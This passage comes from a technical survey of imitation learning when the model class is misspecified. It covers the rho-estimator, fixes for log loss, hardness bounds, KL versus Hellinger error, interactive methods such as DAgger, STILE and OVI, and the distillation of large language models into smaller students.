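The data contain enough information to avoid this amplification. Rohatgi and colleagues show it with the rho-estimator, a method that the statisticians Yannick Baraud and Lucien Birgé developed for misspecified models. For each recorded trajectory $o_i$ it compares two policies by a bounded score, and it returns

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\sqrt{P_{\pi'}(o_i)}-\sqrt{P_\pi(o_i)}}{\sqrt{P_{\pi'}(o_i)}+\sqrt{P_\pi(o_i)}}.$$

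Like disagreement-based regression, the method evaluates each candidate by its worst comparison with another member of the class. The score lies between $-1$ and 1, and is positive when $\pi'$ assigns the trajectory a higher probability than $\pi$ does. It depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so the environment's unknown transition probabilities cancel and the method works for imitation in general.

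In the coin example, the rare texts can now change an average by at most 0.001. On the common texts, the rival's comparison with the good model averages about 0.39. The good model's worst comparison, with itself, is zero, so the method picks the good model.

The general proof rests on an inequality that relates the score to the Hellinger distance. Write $D^2(\pi)$ for the squared distance between $P_\pi$ and $P^\star$. The expected comparison of $\pi$ with $\pi'$ is at least $\tfrac38D^2(\pi)-4D^2(\pi')$ and at most $4D^2(\pi)-\tfrac38D^2(\pi')$. With unlimited data, applying the lower bound to $\hat\pi$ and the upper bound to $\bar\pi$ gives

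$$\tfrac38D^2(\hat\pi)-4D^2(\bar\pi)\le\text{worst comparison of }\hat\pi\le\text{worst comparison of }\bar\pi\le4D^2(\bar\pi).$$

Hence $D^2(\hat\pi)\le\tfrac{64}3D^2(\bar\pi)$, a factor of about 21 that does not depend on the horizon. For finite samples, the proof gives a factor of 68 and a statistical error of order $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, the same rate that log loss achieves in the well-specified case.

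The score is hard to compute. It contains the probability of the whole trajectory, so it does not split into a sum of losses for single tokens. The learner must also maximise over the class for every candidate. Neither step is practical for a large neural network.

### Repairing log loss

For finite samples, Rohatgi and colleagues show that log loss satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to constants,

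$$D^2(P_{\hat\pi},P^\star)\lesssim\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)+\log W\log(1/\delta)}{n}+\frac{H\log W}{\delta}\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D^2(P_\pi,P^\star).$$

The approximation factor now contains $1/\delta$, so asking for 99% confidence instead of 90% makes it ten times as large. This effect is real, because a single unlucky text can change the outcome. Suppose the good model fails on one prompt in 115,000, with a loss of 2.3 nats on each of 1,000 tokens, and the learner has 2,303 texts. The sample has a 2% chance of containing such a prompt. If it does, the good model's loss on that text is about 2,300 nats. A rival that gives the correct first token a probability of 4/5 on all other prompts has a total loss of only about 514 nats, so minimizing log loss selects the rival. The rival's squared distance is 0.21, against 0.000017 for the good model. A much larger sample would correct the choice, since the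 good model has the lower average loss, 0.02 nats against 0.22.

Cross-validation removes the factor $1/\delta$. The learner fits a model by log loss on each of several separate parts of the data, and each fit gives an acceptable model with probability at least 1/2. It then chooses among these models by running the rho-estimator on fresh data. With eight fits, the chance that all of them fail is at most 1/256, and the rho-estimator takes little compute because it needs only 64 comparisons. The resulting approximation factor is of order $H\log W$.

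The dependence on $W$ is a separate problem. If a model gives probability zero to a token that the expert uses, its log loss is infinite however rare that token is, and the approximation factor has no upper limit. Smoothing helps when the expert is itself a model whose probabilities the learner can read, as in distillation, where a small model learns from a large one. The learner replaces each token probability $\pi$ in the loss by

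$$(1-\lambda)\pi+\lambda\pi^\star,\qquad\lambda=\frac1{H^2n}.$$

For $H=1{,}000$ and $n=10{,}000$, the learner's log loss on any token can then exceed the expert's by at most $\log10^{10}\approx23$ nats. The approximation factor is of order $H\log(Hn)/\delta$, and cross-validation can again remove the $1/\delta$.

Mixing the probabilities of whole texts would also remove the dependence on the horizon. If the learner scores each text by the average of $P_\pi$ and $P^\star$, its loss on any text exceeds the expert's by at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. In the coin example, the good model's average excess loss falls from 2.3 to 0.0007, while the rival model's is 0.34. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this objective has a constant approximation factor, but they expect it to be impractical too, because it no longer splits into a separate loss for each token.

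### The barrier for step-by-step objectives

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no learner that fits the policy one position at a time can guarantee a factor below order $H$. This bound applies to every objective that sums a loss over positions, if the class has a separate component for each position. It holds even if the learner knows the expert's policy exactly up to the position it is fitting.

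In the proof, the expert ignores the prompt and always writes the same secret string of $H$ bits. Prompts are random strings of the same length. At each position, the learner must choose a component that encodes a guess at the whole secret string. The component writes the next bit of its guess, unless the prompt equals the guess or the text so far contradicts the guess, in which case it writes an error symbol. The best policy uses the secret string as its guess at every position, so it fails on only one of the $2^H$ prompts.

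A learner that works forwards chooses the early components without access to the later bits. Whenever the next bit contradicts its current guess, it has to switch to another, and every additional guess adds a prompt on which the policy fails. For $H=20$, a learner that keeps each guess as long as possible uses 10.5 different guesses on average, so its error is 10.5 times the minimum. The rho-estimator avoids this problem by comparing whole texts, so it can choose the same guess at every position.

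However, the best policy in this construction is almost perfect. It fails on about one prompt in a million for $H=20$ and one in $10^{301}$ for $H=1{,}000$. The theorem therefore does not settle whether every step-by-step objective must amplify misspecification of a noticeable size. The earlier examples show that log loss does. The theorem is also less informative about ordinary language models, which use the same parameters at every position.

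### What fast algorithms can achieve

A fast algorithm need not work one position at a time, so the barrier does not settle what is possible in reasonable computing time. To study this, Rohatgi and colleagues use autoregressive linear models, in which

$$\pi_\theta(a_h\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{h-1})\propto\exp\langle\theta,\phi(x,a_1,\dots,a_h)\rangle$$

for a known vector $\phi$ of $d$ features. They resemble a language model in which only the last layer can learn. The log-likelihood is concave in $\theta$, so gradient ascent maximises it in polynomial time. With cross-validation, this gives a factor of order $H$ when the predictions $\langle\theta,\phi\rangle$ and the number of possible tokens are bounded.

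Reducing the factor to a constant in polynomial time is probably impossible. The evidence comes from a problem in cryptography called learning parity with noise. Each example consists of random bits and a label that records whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones, except that noise sometimes flips the label. Cryptographers believe that telling such data from pure noise takes far more than polynomial time. Rohatgi and colleagues hide a problem of this kind in text by spreading the signal over $H$ tokens, each of which looks almost random. If the cryptographic assumption holds, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee a factor of

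$$\exp\big((\log\max\{d,H\})^{1-c}\big)$$

for any constant $c>0$. The result applies even to learners whose output lies outside the class. It also implies that a perfect optimiser for log loss would not be enough, since these models already have a fast one.

This expression grows more slowly than any power of $H$. With $c=1/2$ and $d=H=10^6$, it is 41, while $\sqrt H$ is 1,000. The theorem therefore left a wide gap between the factors it ruled out and the factor of order $H$ that fast algorithms achieved.

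Rohatgi and colleagues narrowed the gap for binary tokens by using more computation to improve accuracy. Their algorithm divides the text into blocks of $K$ tokens and learns each block with a constant approximation factor, using a relaxed version of the rho-estimator. The overall factor is of order $H/K$. The running time is polynomial for any fixed $K$, but it rises steeply with $K$. At $H=1{,}000$ and $K=10$, the factor is about 100 and the running time is of order $e^{100}$, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent.

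*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* then settled the question for proper learners with binary tokens, when the dimension $d$ may be arbitrarily large. Its polynomial-time algorithm has a factor of order $\min\{d,\sqrt H\}$. When $d$ exceeds $\sqrt H$, the algorithm reduces the weight of texts with unusually large gradients, so that a few texts the good model cannot explain no longer dominate the fit. It then adds back a small multiple $\tau$ of the ordinary gradient, because reweighting alone might also discard useful evidence. If a share $\alpha$ of the probability lies on texts that the good model cannot explain, the two steps leave errors of order

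$$\frac\alpha\tau+\tau H\alpha.$$

The sum is smallest at $\tau=1/\sqrt H$, where both terms equal $\sqrt H\,\alpha$. For $H=1{,}000$, the multiplier on $\alpha$ is about 32 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

The proof of the matching lower bound turns a hard graph-labelling problem into a problem about text with $H$ of order $m^2$ tokens. If a perfect labelling exists, some model in the class has a squared distance of at most $2/m$. If every labelling violates most of the constraints, every model's probability of a one is wrong by order $1/m$ on a constant share of prompts. Over $m^2$ tokens, this changes the number of ones by order $m$, which is as large as the random variation, so even a single text provides evidence of the error. A proper learner with a factor well below $m$, which is of order $\sqrt H$, could therefore tell the two cases apart. No polynomial-time learner can do this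 for every dimension unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt. Fast learners whose output lies outside the model class might still do better.

### The same learner, measured by divergence

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the growth of the approximation factor with $H$ is an effect of the Hellinger distance. They measure both the learner's error and the best error in the class by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of whole texts, which is what log loss minimises. This divergence is exactly the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so adding up the steps costs no extra factor. For a class that shares its parameters across positions, they bound the error of log loss, up to constants, by

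$$(1+\eta)\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(P^\star\|P_\pi)+\frac{(1+\eta)^2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{(H\log W+1)\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

for any $\eta>0$. The approximation factor no longer depends on the horizon, which appears in the statistical term instead.

This is consistent with Rohatgi and colleagues. In the chain of inequalities above, log loss with unlimited data satisfies $\mathrm{KL}(P^\star\|P_{\hat\pi})\le\mathrm{KL}(P^\star\|P_{\bar\pi})$ with a factor of exactly one. The factor $H\log W$ enters only in the last step, which converts the good model's KL divergence into its Hellinger distance. In the coin example, log loss chooses the rival because its KL divergence of 2.0 is the lowest in the class, but the rival's Hellinger error is almost 400 times the best in the class.

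Xu and colleagues prove that when each position has its own component, the statistical term must depend on the horizon $H$. In the worst case, the divergence is at least of order $H\log|\Pi_0|/n$, where $\Pi_0$ is the set of choices at each position. Their extension to shared parameters is less convincing. They point out that restricting the learner to shared parameters can only increase its total divergence, but the increase could come from approximation error rather than the statistical term.

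A simple example still supports their conclusion for proper learners. Suppose the sample has 10,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each, and two candidate experts agree except on prompts that occur with probability 1/10,000. On those prompts, one expert writes each token as a 1 with probability 0.9, and the other does so with probability 0.1. With probability 37%, the sample contains no such prompt and the learner has to guess. A wrong guess adds 1.76 nats per token on those prompts, which raises the average divergence by 0.18 nats. Doubling the length of the texts would double this increase. The squared Hellinger distance, however, is at most 0.0002 at any length.

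The loss arises because the learner must commit to one model. A learner that could choose between the two models by coin toss at the start of each text, and follow that choice throughout, would lose at most $\log2$ nats on such a prompt, however long the text.

In general, the factor $1+\eta$ cannot be exactly one without a slower statistical rate. Xu and colleagues show this with a single token. The expert tosses a coin whose probability of heads differs from 1/2 by $1/(10\sqrt n)$, and the class contains models that assign heads probability 1/4 and 3/4. With $n$ tosses, no learner can reliably tell which side the coin favours. For at least one of the two directions, the learner chooses the wrong model with probability at least 1/3, and this error increases its divergence by about $0.22/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 tosses, the increase is 0.0022, well above the $1/n=0.0001$ that a fast rate would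 suggest.

### Which measure suits which purpose

The divergence is the right measure when the model is used for its probabilities. In data compression, for example, it equals the average number of extra nats needed to encode the expert's text with the model. The rival is better for this purpose, by 0.3 nats per text. We can also compare two models' divergences without knowing the expert's probabilities, because the difference between the models' log losses on held-out text estimates the difference between their divergences.

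For a model that generates text, the Hellinger distance usually corresponds better to what users care about. If the reward for a text lies between 0 and 1, the good model loses at most 0.001 on average, while the rival can lose 0.68. A low KL divergence also guarantees a small loss of reward, since the loss is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. But for the rival this bound is 1, which is already the largest possible loss. The general Hellinger bound for log loss is also uninformative here, because it limits the squared distance to 4.6 when the maximum is 2. With unlimited data, the guarantee for the rho-estimator limits the squared distance to 0.043 and so the loss of reward to 0.21.

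Xu and colleagues prefer to have the horizon in the statistical term because more data can reduce it. More data can reduce the excess over the lowest divergence, but they do not bring the rival's squared distance below 0.79. The lowest divergence can also grow with the horizon. If the texts in the coin example were 2,000 tokens long, the good model's divergence would double to 4.6 while its squared distance stayed at 0.002. In the one-parameter class, every model has a divergence of at least 0.31 at every horizon, so a bound based on the divergence can never guarantee a loss of reward below about 0.40, even though the model with $\theta=0$ loses at most $1/H$.

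An unbounded penalty may be appropriate if the rare prompts matter far out of proportion to their frequency, for example because they describe emergencies. Even then, the divergence measures how little probability the model assigns to the expert's text, not how harmful the model's own text is. Giving those prompts more weight in a reward would express the aim more directly.

The choice of measure also affects how an evaluator can detect a bad fit. Held-out log loss would rank the rival above the good model, and a larger test set would make that ranking more certain. An evaluator can detect the problem from a few generated texts. On common prompts, ten texts from the rival average about 532 ones each, more than six standard errors above the expert's 500.

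## What interaction with the expert or the environment adds

An interactive learner can add to the expert's recordings in three ways. It can query the expert about states that its own policy reaches. It can run policies in the environment and observe where they lead, without advice from the expert. Or it can reset the environment to a chosen state and practise from there, which usually requires a simulator. Queries take the expert's time, and trials on a real robot can damage it, so it is useful to know which kind of access a problem needs.

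### Asking about the learner's own states

Ross and Bagnell's Forward algorithm trains a separate policy for each step, in order. For step 5, the learner runs the policies it has already fitted for steps 1 to 4, asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches, and fits the fifth policy to the answers. Each policy therefore trains on the kind of states in which it will be used. But a task with 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, and the learner has nothing usable until it has fitted the last one. The order-$H$ barrier from the previous section also applies to some interactive methods that fit one step at a time.

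Ross and colleagues replaced this with DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which trains one policy for all steps:

1. Fit a policy to the expert's recorded trajectories.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these states, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Fit a new policy to the whole dataset and return to step 2.

After $N$ rounds, the learner keeps the policy that performed best in validation. The expert may also take over at random moments in step 2, so that a poor early policy does not fill the dataset with states that later policies never visit.

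The analysis treats this loop as online learning, where a learner repeatedly commits to a choice and then incurs a loss that may change from round to round. In round $i$ the choice is a policy $\pi_i$. The loss $\ell_i(\pi)$ measures how much $\pi$ disagrees with the expert on the states that $\pi_i$ visits, so $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is the error of $\pi_i$ on its own states. An algorithm has no regret if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Its smallest loss cannot exceed its average loss, so

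$$\min_i\ell_i(\pi_i)\le\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\pi_i)\le\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N,\qquad\varepsilon_N=\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\pi),$$

where the regret $\gamma_N$ tends to zero. Refitting to all past data has no regret if the loss is strongly convex, as regularised squared error is. About $H$ rounds, up to logarithms, then make the regret negligible over a whole trajectory.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game, where a linear controller learned from a person's steering. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. A lap gave about 1,000 examples, so DAgger needed far fewer rounds than the theory suggests.

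In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The learner used linear classifiers on visible features, so its policy class almost certainly did not contain the expert. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never demonstrated how to get unstuck. The policies trained with DAgger did learn this. The best one travelled an average of 3,030 units out of about 4,250, but the experiment does not show how much of the remaining gap is due to misspecification.

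### The two premises of DAgger

The bound given earlier for policies judged on their own states implies that DAgger's excess cost is at most $uH\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. This guarantee is useful only if mistakes are recoverable, so that $u$ is small, and some policy in the class does well on the visited states, so that $\varepsilon_N$ is small.

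If one mistake can lose the reward from all remaining steps, $u$ can be as large as $H$, which makes the bound quadratic in $H$, as for behaviour cloning. The second premise can fail even if the class fits the expert's recordings well. For example, a simple controller can represent the gentle steering that keeps a car in its lane, but it may not be able to represent the response needed to get out of a skid.

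When the class is misspecified, the policy that agrees most with the expert may not be the one that performs best. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel, and the expert always crosses a narrow bridge, which earns a reward of 1. A longer road to the same place earns 0.9. On the bridge, wind blows from the left or the right with equal probability. The expert feels the wind and leans against it, but the robot has no wind sensor, so half the time it falls and earns nothing. It can copy the expert everywhere else.

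At the fork, the expert always says to take the bridge. A robot that does so disagrees with the expert 0.5 times per run on average and earns 0.5. A robot that takes the road disagrees once per run, at the fork, and earns 0.9. DAgger favors the policy with fewer disagreements, so it sends the robot over the bridge however many queries it makes. One wrong lean loses the whole reward, so $u=1$ and the bound on the lost reward is 0.5. The robot loses exactly that much, whereas the best policy in its class, which takes the road, loses 0.1.

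### When the learner can do without queries

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) starts from a problem practitioners often report, that policies given their own previous actions as input can do well on held-out recordings but fail badly in use. For example, if a driver switches between accelerating and braking once every 50 steps, a policy that always repeats the previous action is right 98% of the time on the recordings, but once it accelerates it never brakes.

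Some earlier researchers attributed such failures to causal confusion, in which the learner mistakes the previous action for the cause of the next. Spencer and colleagues instead attribute them to the covariate shift that the policy's own actions create.

Whether correcting this shift requires querying the expert depends on the density ratio between the learner's states and the expert's. If the policy class contains the expert's policy, behaviour cloning often works with enough recordings alone. If the class is misspecified but the density ratio is bounded, the recordings still cover every state the learner reaches, even if some are rare. The learner can then run its policy to estimate the ratio and use it to reweight the recordings, which requires trials in the environment but no new answers from the expert. If the learner reaches states that the recordings never contain, reweighting cannot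 supply the missing labels.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* uses the term "Goldilocks" regime for problems that behaviour cloning does not easily solve but that remain feasible. The paper proposes three loss functions for this regime, which correct the density ratio or match the states that follow each action. They require that the expert can recover from a mistake in one step, which is often a very strong assumption. These loss functions would not help the robot at the bridge, because no recording shows the road.

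### Competing with the closest achievable policy

A learner that can run policies can compare the states and actions they lead to instead of counting disagreements. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues begin with an ideal case in which the learner knows the environment's dynamics and can therefore compute the distribution $d^\pi$ of states and actions that each policy $\pi$ visits. For each pair of policies, their tournament method, STILE, finds the function $f$, with values between $-1$ and 1, whose average differs most between the two. It then chooses the policy whose averages of all these functions are closest to the averages in the expert's recordings.

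Let $\bar\pi$ be the policy in the class closest to the expert, and let $\Delta = \sum_{s,a}|d^{\bar\pi}(s,a)-d^{\text{expert}}(s,a)|$ be its distance from the expert. With unlimited recordings, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ is at most $3\Delta$ from the expert. Consider the function $f$ for the pair $\hat\pi$ and $\bar\pi$. Its average under $\bar\pi$ is within $\Delta$ of its average under the expert. The same holds for $\hat\pi$, because the method chooses the policy with the smallest worst deviation, and the worst deviation of $\bar\pi$ is at most $\Delta$. So $\hat\pi$ and $\bar\pi$ are at most $2\Delta$ apart, and $\bar\pi$ is $\Delta$ from the expert, which gives the $3\Delta$ bound.

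With a discount factor $\gamma$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the lost reward is at most

$$\frac{3\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\text{order }\frac1{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is now the number of recorded states and actions. The approximation factor does not depend on any density ratio. But the method compares every pair of policies, which means about 500 billion comparisons for a class of a million.

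The closest policy may also earn less than another policy in the class. In the delivery example, STILE also chooses the bridge, because half of the bridge runs match the expert's exactly and none of the road runs do. This choice is reasonable if the learner has no information about the reward, which might depend on crossing the bridge. To prefer the road, the learner needs the information that the reward depends only on the delivery.

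Inverse reinforcement learning can use such knowledge, in the form of a class $\mathcal R$ of possible rewards. It looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the expert over all rewards in $\mathcal R$. The learner repeatedly moves the reward towards one under which the expert does much better than the policies so far, then improves the policy for that reward. If every reward in $\mathcal R$ depends only on delivery and its timing, the road has the smaller shortfall.

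### Where to practise

Finding a good policy for each new reward can take exponentially many trials, as in the tree with one rewarding leaf. More efficient methods reset the learner to states from the expert's recordings and work backwards from the last step. At each step, the learner starts from the expert's states at that step and picks the policy in its class that does best from there, keeping the policies for later steps fixed.

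Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out two ways this fails when the learner cannot copy the expert. The learner may be unable to reach the expert's states, as when a humanoid robot learns to finish a backflip from the halfway point but cannot get that far. Or it may reach a state but be unable to do what the expert does next, like a robot arm that brings a peg to a hole but lacks the sense of touch needed to insert it. The delivery robot would practise only on the bridge, so it would never learn to follow the road, and the road would look worthless from the fork.

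To measure how much this matters, they define the reward-agnostic policy completeness error. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of reset states. The advantage $A_r^\pi(s,a)$ is how much more of reward $r$ the learner earns from state $s$ by first taking action $a$ and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. The error is

$$\varepsilon_\Pi=\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\ r\in\mathcal R}\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}\big[\max_aA_r^\pi(s,a)\big]-\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho,\ a\sim\pi'}\big[A_r^\pi(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

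The first term is the best improvement possible when the learner can choose any action in each state, and the second is the best improvement that a policy in the class can make. The difference can be small even if the class does not contain the expert, as long as other actions work about as well.

Their algorithm, GUITAR, then loses at most

$$H\varepsilon_\Pi+H^2\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{k}}$$

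with unlimited recordings and resets to the expert's states. Here $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the inaccuracy of the policy updates and $k$ is the number of reward updates. More computation and more trials shrink the last two terms but not the first. In the delivery example, the first term is 0.5, the loss of a robot that takes the bridge.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe the first term as linear in the horizon, but this holds only if $\varepsilon_\Pi$ does not grow with $H$. Suppose even the best policy in the class errs on 0.1% of the expert's states, and each error can lose the reward of up to 100 steps. Then $\varepsilon_\Pi$ can reach 0.1, which makes the first term 10, the same as the quadratic bound for behaviour cloning. They acknowledge that their condition does not capture whether a policy can recover from its own mistakes.

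They address unreachable states by also resetting the learner to states from offline data, such as recordings of a less skilled robot with the same body. Ideally these data cover the states of the best policy the learner can achieve. Let $C_B$ be the largest density ratio between that policy's states and the offline data. With $n$ expert examples and $m$ offline examples, the factor on $H\varepsilon_\Pi$ changes from $1+\sqrt{c/n}$ to $C_B(1+\sqrt{c/(n+m)})$, where $c=\log(|\Pi||\mathcal R|/\delta)$. If $n=100$ and $c=20$, even unlimited offline data lower this factor only when $C_B$ is below 1.45. However, this comparison treats $\varepsilon_\Pi$ as fixed, and the main benefit may be that practising in reachable states lowers it.

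The experiments compared resets to reachable states with resets to the expert's states, where possible, and with no resets at all:

| Source of misspecification | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked route | A barrier closes the expert's path through a maze, and the detour earns 0.9 instead of 1 | Only the interactive learner with reachable resets solved the maze |
| Time limit | Episodes end after 50 steps, before the second half of the maze | Reachable resets sped up learning |
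| Different body | A humanoid has a 50% larger right thigh and different joint ranges, or a four-legged robot has 38% larger leg segments | Reachable resets sped up learning, and expert resets were impossible |

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 10 random seeds and the others with five. The results support the theory, but the set-up was favourable. The reachable states came from the best policy the learner could achieve, which is normally unknown. Behaviour cloning did poorly on the expert's data, with or without the data from this policy, but they did not test it on the policy's data alone. In the blocked maze, the learned reward could depend only on the robot's horizontal position, which in effect built in the knowledge that the route did not matter.

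### Learning what actions are worth to the expert

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, replace the requirement that the learner's class contain the expert's policy with the requirement that a class $\mathcal Q$ of value functions contain the expert's value function $Q^{\text{E}}(x,a)$, here without discounting.

A complicated policy can have a simple value function, because the expert's choice between equally good actions does not affect the value. In one construction, the expert sees $b$ bits and uses an arbitrary rule to choose between two equally good actions, picking each for half of the possible inputs. With $b=10$, a class that contains every such expert has at least $2^{1013}$ policies, but a family of value functions with only two parameters includes the value function of every one of these experts.

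The method starts from an exact expression for the lost reward,

$$J(\pi_{\text{E}})-J(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{x\sim d_h^\pi}\big[Q^{\text{E}}(x,\pi_{\text{E}})-Q^{\text{E}}(x,\pi)\big],$$

where $d_h^\pi$ is the distribution of the learner's states at step $h$ and $Q(x,\pi)$ is the average value of the actions that $\pi$ takes in $x$. The learner does not know $Q^{\text{E}}$, but the sum cannot exceed what it would be if each step used the least favourable function in $\mathcal Q$. A policy that does well against all of these functions therefore does well against the right one. The states in the formula are the learner's own, which is why the method needs queries.

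The algorithm, OVI, builds the policy one step at a time, like the Forward algorithm. At step $h$ it does the following:

1. Run the finished policies for the earlier steps, and ask the expert for an action in each state they reach.
2. Start from a policy that chooses among all actions with equal probability.
3. Find the function in $\mathcal Q$ that rates the expert's actions highest relative to the current policy's.
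4. Make each action more likely in proportion to $e^{\eta Q(x,a)}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and return to item 3.

The final policy for step $h$ is the average over all rounds. Working step by step keeps the states fixed while the policy changes.

If the total reward is at most 1, the number of queries needed for a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ is of order $H^5/\varepsilon^4$, times the logarithms of the number of actions and of $|\mathcal Q|/\delta$. For $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $H^5/\varepsilon^4$ is a billion. A variant reduces this factor to $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, or 100,000, but still needs about as many trials in the environment. Methods that fit the expert's policy depend much less on the horizon when their class contains that policy.

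### Why recordings are not enough for values

An offline learner with the same value class can fail no matter how many recordings it has. Suppose the expert starts at a junction. Turning left leads to a room where every action earns 1, and turning right leads to a room with two buttons, one that earns 1 and one that earns nothing. The expert knows the correct button, so both turns are worth 1 to it, but it always turns left. The recordings never show the room on the right, so they are consistent with two value functions, one for each button that could be correct.

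A policy based only on these values turns left or right with equal probability. Either button in the right-hand room could be the correct one, and in at least one of these two cases the policy presses the wrong button at least half the time it enters that room. It therefore loses at least 1/4 on average. Viano and colleagues prove this bound for a broad class of policies derived from value functions, using an environment with three states. Querying the expert once in the right-hand room would identify the correct button.

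An offline learner could copy the left turn if there were only one junction. If there are many junctions and the expert's turn differs arbitrarily from one to the next, the learner has to see the expert at most of them. Viano and colleagues show that every offline method then needs on the order of $S/\varepsilon$ trajectories for some problems with $S$ states, even though there are only two steps and $\mathcal Q$ contains only two functions. For 1,000 states and a loss of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 100,000 trajectories, ignoring constants. An offline method could succeed if the expert's states covered all the states the learner might reach.

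In a synthetic environment of this kind, OVI's loss of reward fell much faster than DAgger's. DAgger's trajectories became more similar to the expert's, while OVI's stayed as different as they were at the start. OVI is therefore unsuitable if the learner must resemble the expert in ways that the reward does not measure.

Viano and colleagues also tested smaller learners on four standard control tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. The expert networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the learners' layers had 2 to 64. For the pole task, a network of width 2 has 22 parameters, compared with 4,610 at width 64. The offline methods received ten expert trajectories, and the interactive methods received the expert's answers on ten trajectories of their own. Each result is an average over 50 random seeds.

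At full width, behaviour cloning, DAgger and OVI all performed well. As the networks shrank, behaviour cloning and DAgger got worse, while OVI still did well at width 2. The advantage of interaction varied by task. An offline value-based method beat DAgger on two tasks, while the interactive methods did best on the other two.

These results fit the theory, but network width is only a rough proxy for misspecification. A network with 22 parameters probably cannot represent the expert's value function exactly either, and the theorem does not cover that case. The experiments also used a simplified version of OVI with one policy for all steps, trained on the expert's states as well as the learner's.

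### Limits that interaction does not remove

Querying the expert removes the limit caused by missing labels, as in the button example, but it cannot give the learner an input it lacks. The delivery robot cannot observe the wind, so it would still fall on the bridge half the time, however often it asked the expert. OVI would not solve this either, because the value of leaning left or right depends on the wind, so a class of functions that ignore the wind cannot contain the expert's value function.

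Trials can reveal that the road is better, but in larger problems finding the better route may take too many trials. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound for classes of up to $2^H$ policies that do not contain the expert. To get within 1/4 of the optimum, every learner needs queries or trials in proportion to the size of the class, even if the expert reveals the exact value of any action and the learner can start each trial from any state. With $H=30$, the number can reach a billion. STILE needs recordings only in proportion to the logarithm of the class size, which is about 21 here, because it is given the dynamics. In such problems, the learner therefore mainly lacks knowledge of the environment.

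Knowing the reward does not close this gap. Viano and colleagues prove that a learner who knows the exact reward may still need on the order of $S/\varepsilon$ rounds of interaction, even in a task with two steps. The expert's value function shows both which states are good and which actions lead to them, while the reward shows only which states are good. Researchers do not yet know what guarantees are possible when the learner's value class is also misspecified, or whether value-based imitation helps in language-model distillation, where the smaller model usually cannot represent the larger one.

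## Distilling a large language model into a smaller one

Distillation trains a small language model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher, because the small model takes less compute to run. Distillation tests the theory of imitation in practice. The student often has too few parameters to represent the teacher, so its model class is misspecified, but developers can usually generate as many teacher texts as their compute allows.

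### Off-policy and on-policy distillation

In off-policy distillation, the student learns from texts that the teacher wrote, which is behaviour cloning with the teacher as the expert. The labels can be hard (the tokens the teacher wrote) or soft (its probabilities for every possible next token). In on-policy distillation, the student writes the texts and the teacher scores them, much as the expert in DAgger labels the learner's own states. The score of a token $a$ after a prefix $s$ is

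$$\log\frac{\pi_T(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi$ the student. Training makes tokens with high scores more likely.

Off-policy distillation usually minimises $\mathrm{KL}(P_T\|P_\pi)$ and on-policy distillation minimises $\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi\|P_T)$, where both distributions are over whole texts. The off-policy objective heavily penalises the student for giving low probability to any text the teacher generates. The on-policy objective penalises the student for generating text that the teacher would not, so the student can give low probability to teacher texts that it cannot reproduce.

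### What the theory predicts

When the student cannot represent its teacher, the approximation-factor theorems allow the error of off-policy distillation to grow with the length of the text. Extrapolating from this worst case suggests that weaker students should degrade more on long texts, and that on-policy training should help more as the capacity gap widens. The second prediction does not follow from the theorems, because the rho-estimator can get close to the best student using only the teacher's texts.

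Zhang, Gai and colleagues give a different argument for on-policy training that applies even when each text is a single step. Suppose there are 1,000 types of problem. For each type, the teacher uses an advanced method 99% of the time and a simple one 1% of the time, and both always work. The student can only use the simple method or a similar one that always fails, and it does not know which of the two works. In 10,000 teacher texts, the simple method appears for only about 10% of the types. The student has to guess on the rest, so it fails on about 45% of problems. If it can instead try a method and see the probability the teacher assigns to it, one query per type is enough to identify the method that works.

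They prove that, in general, the number of teacher texts an off-policy learner needs can grow in proportion to the largest ratio between the best student's probability for a response and the teacher's. That ratio is 100 here.

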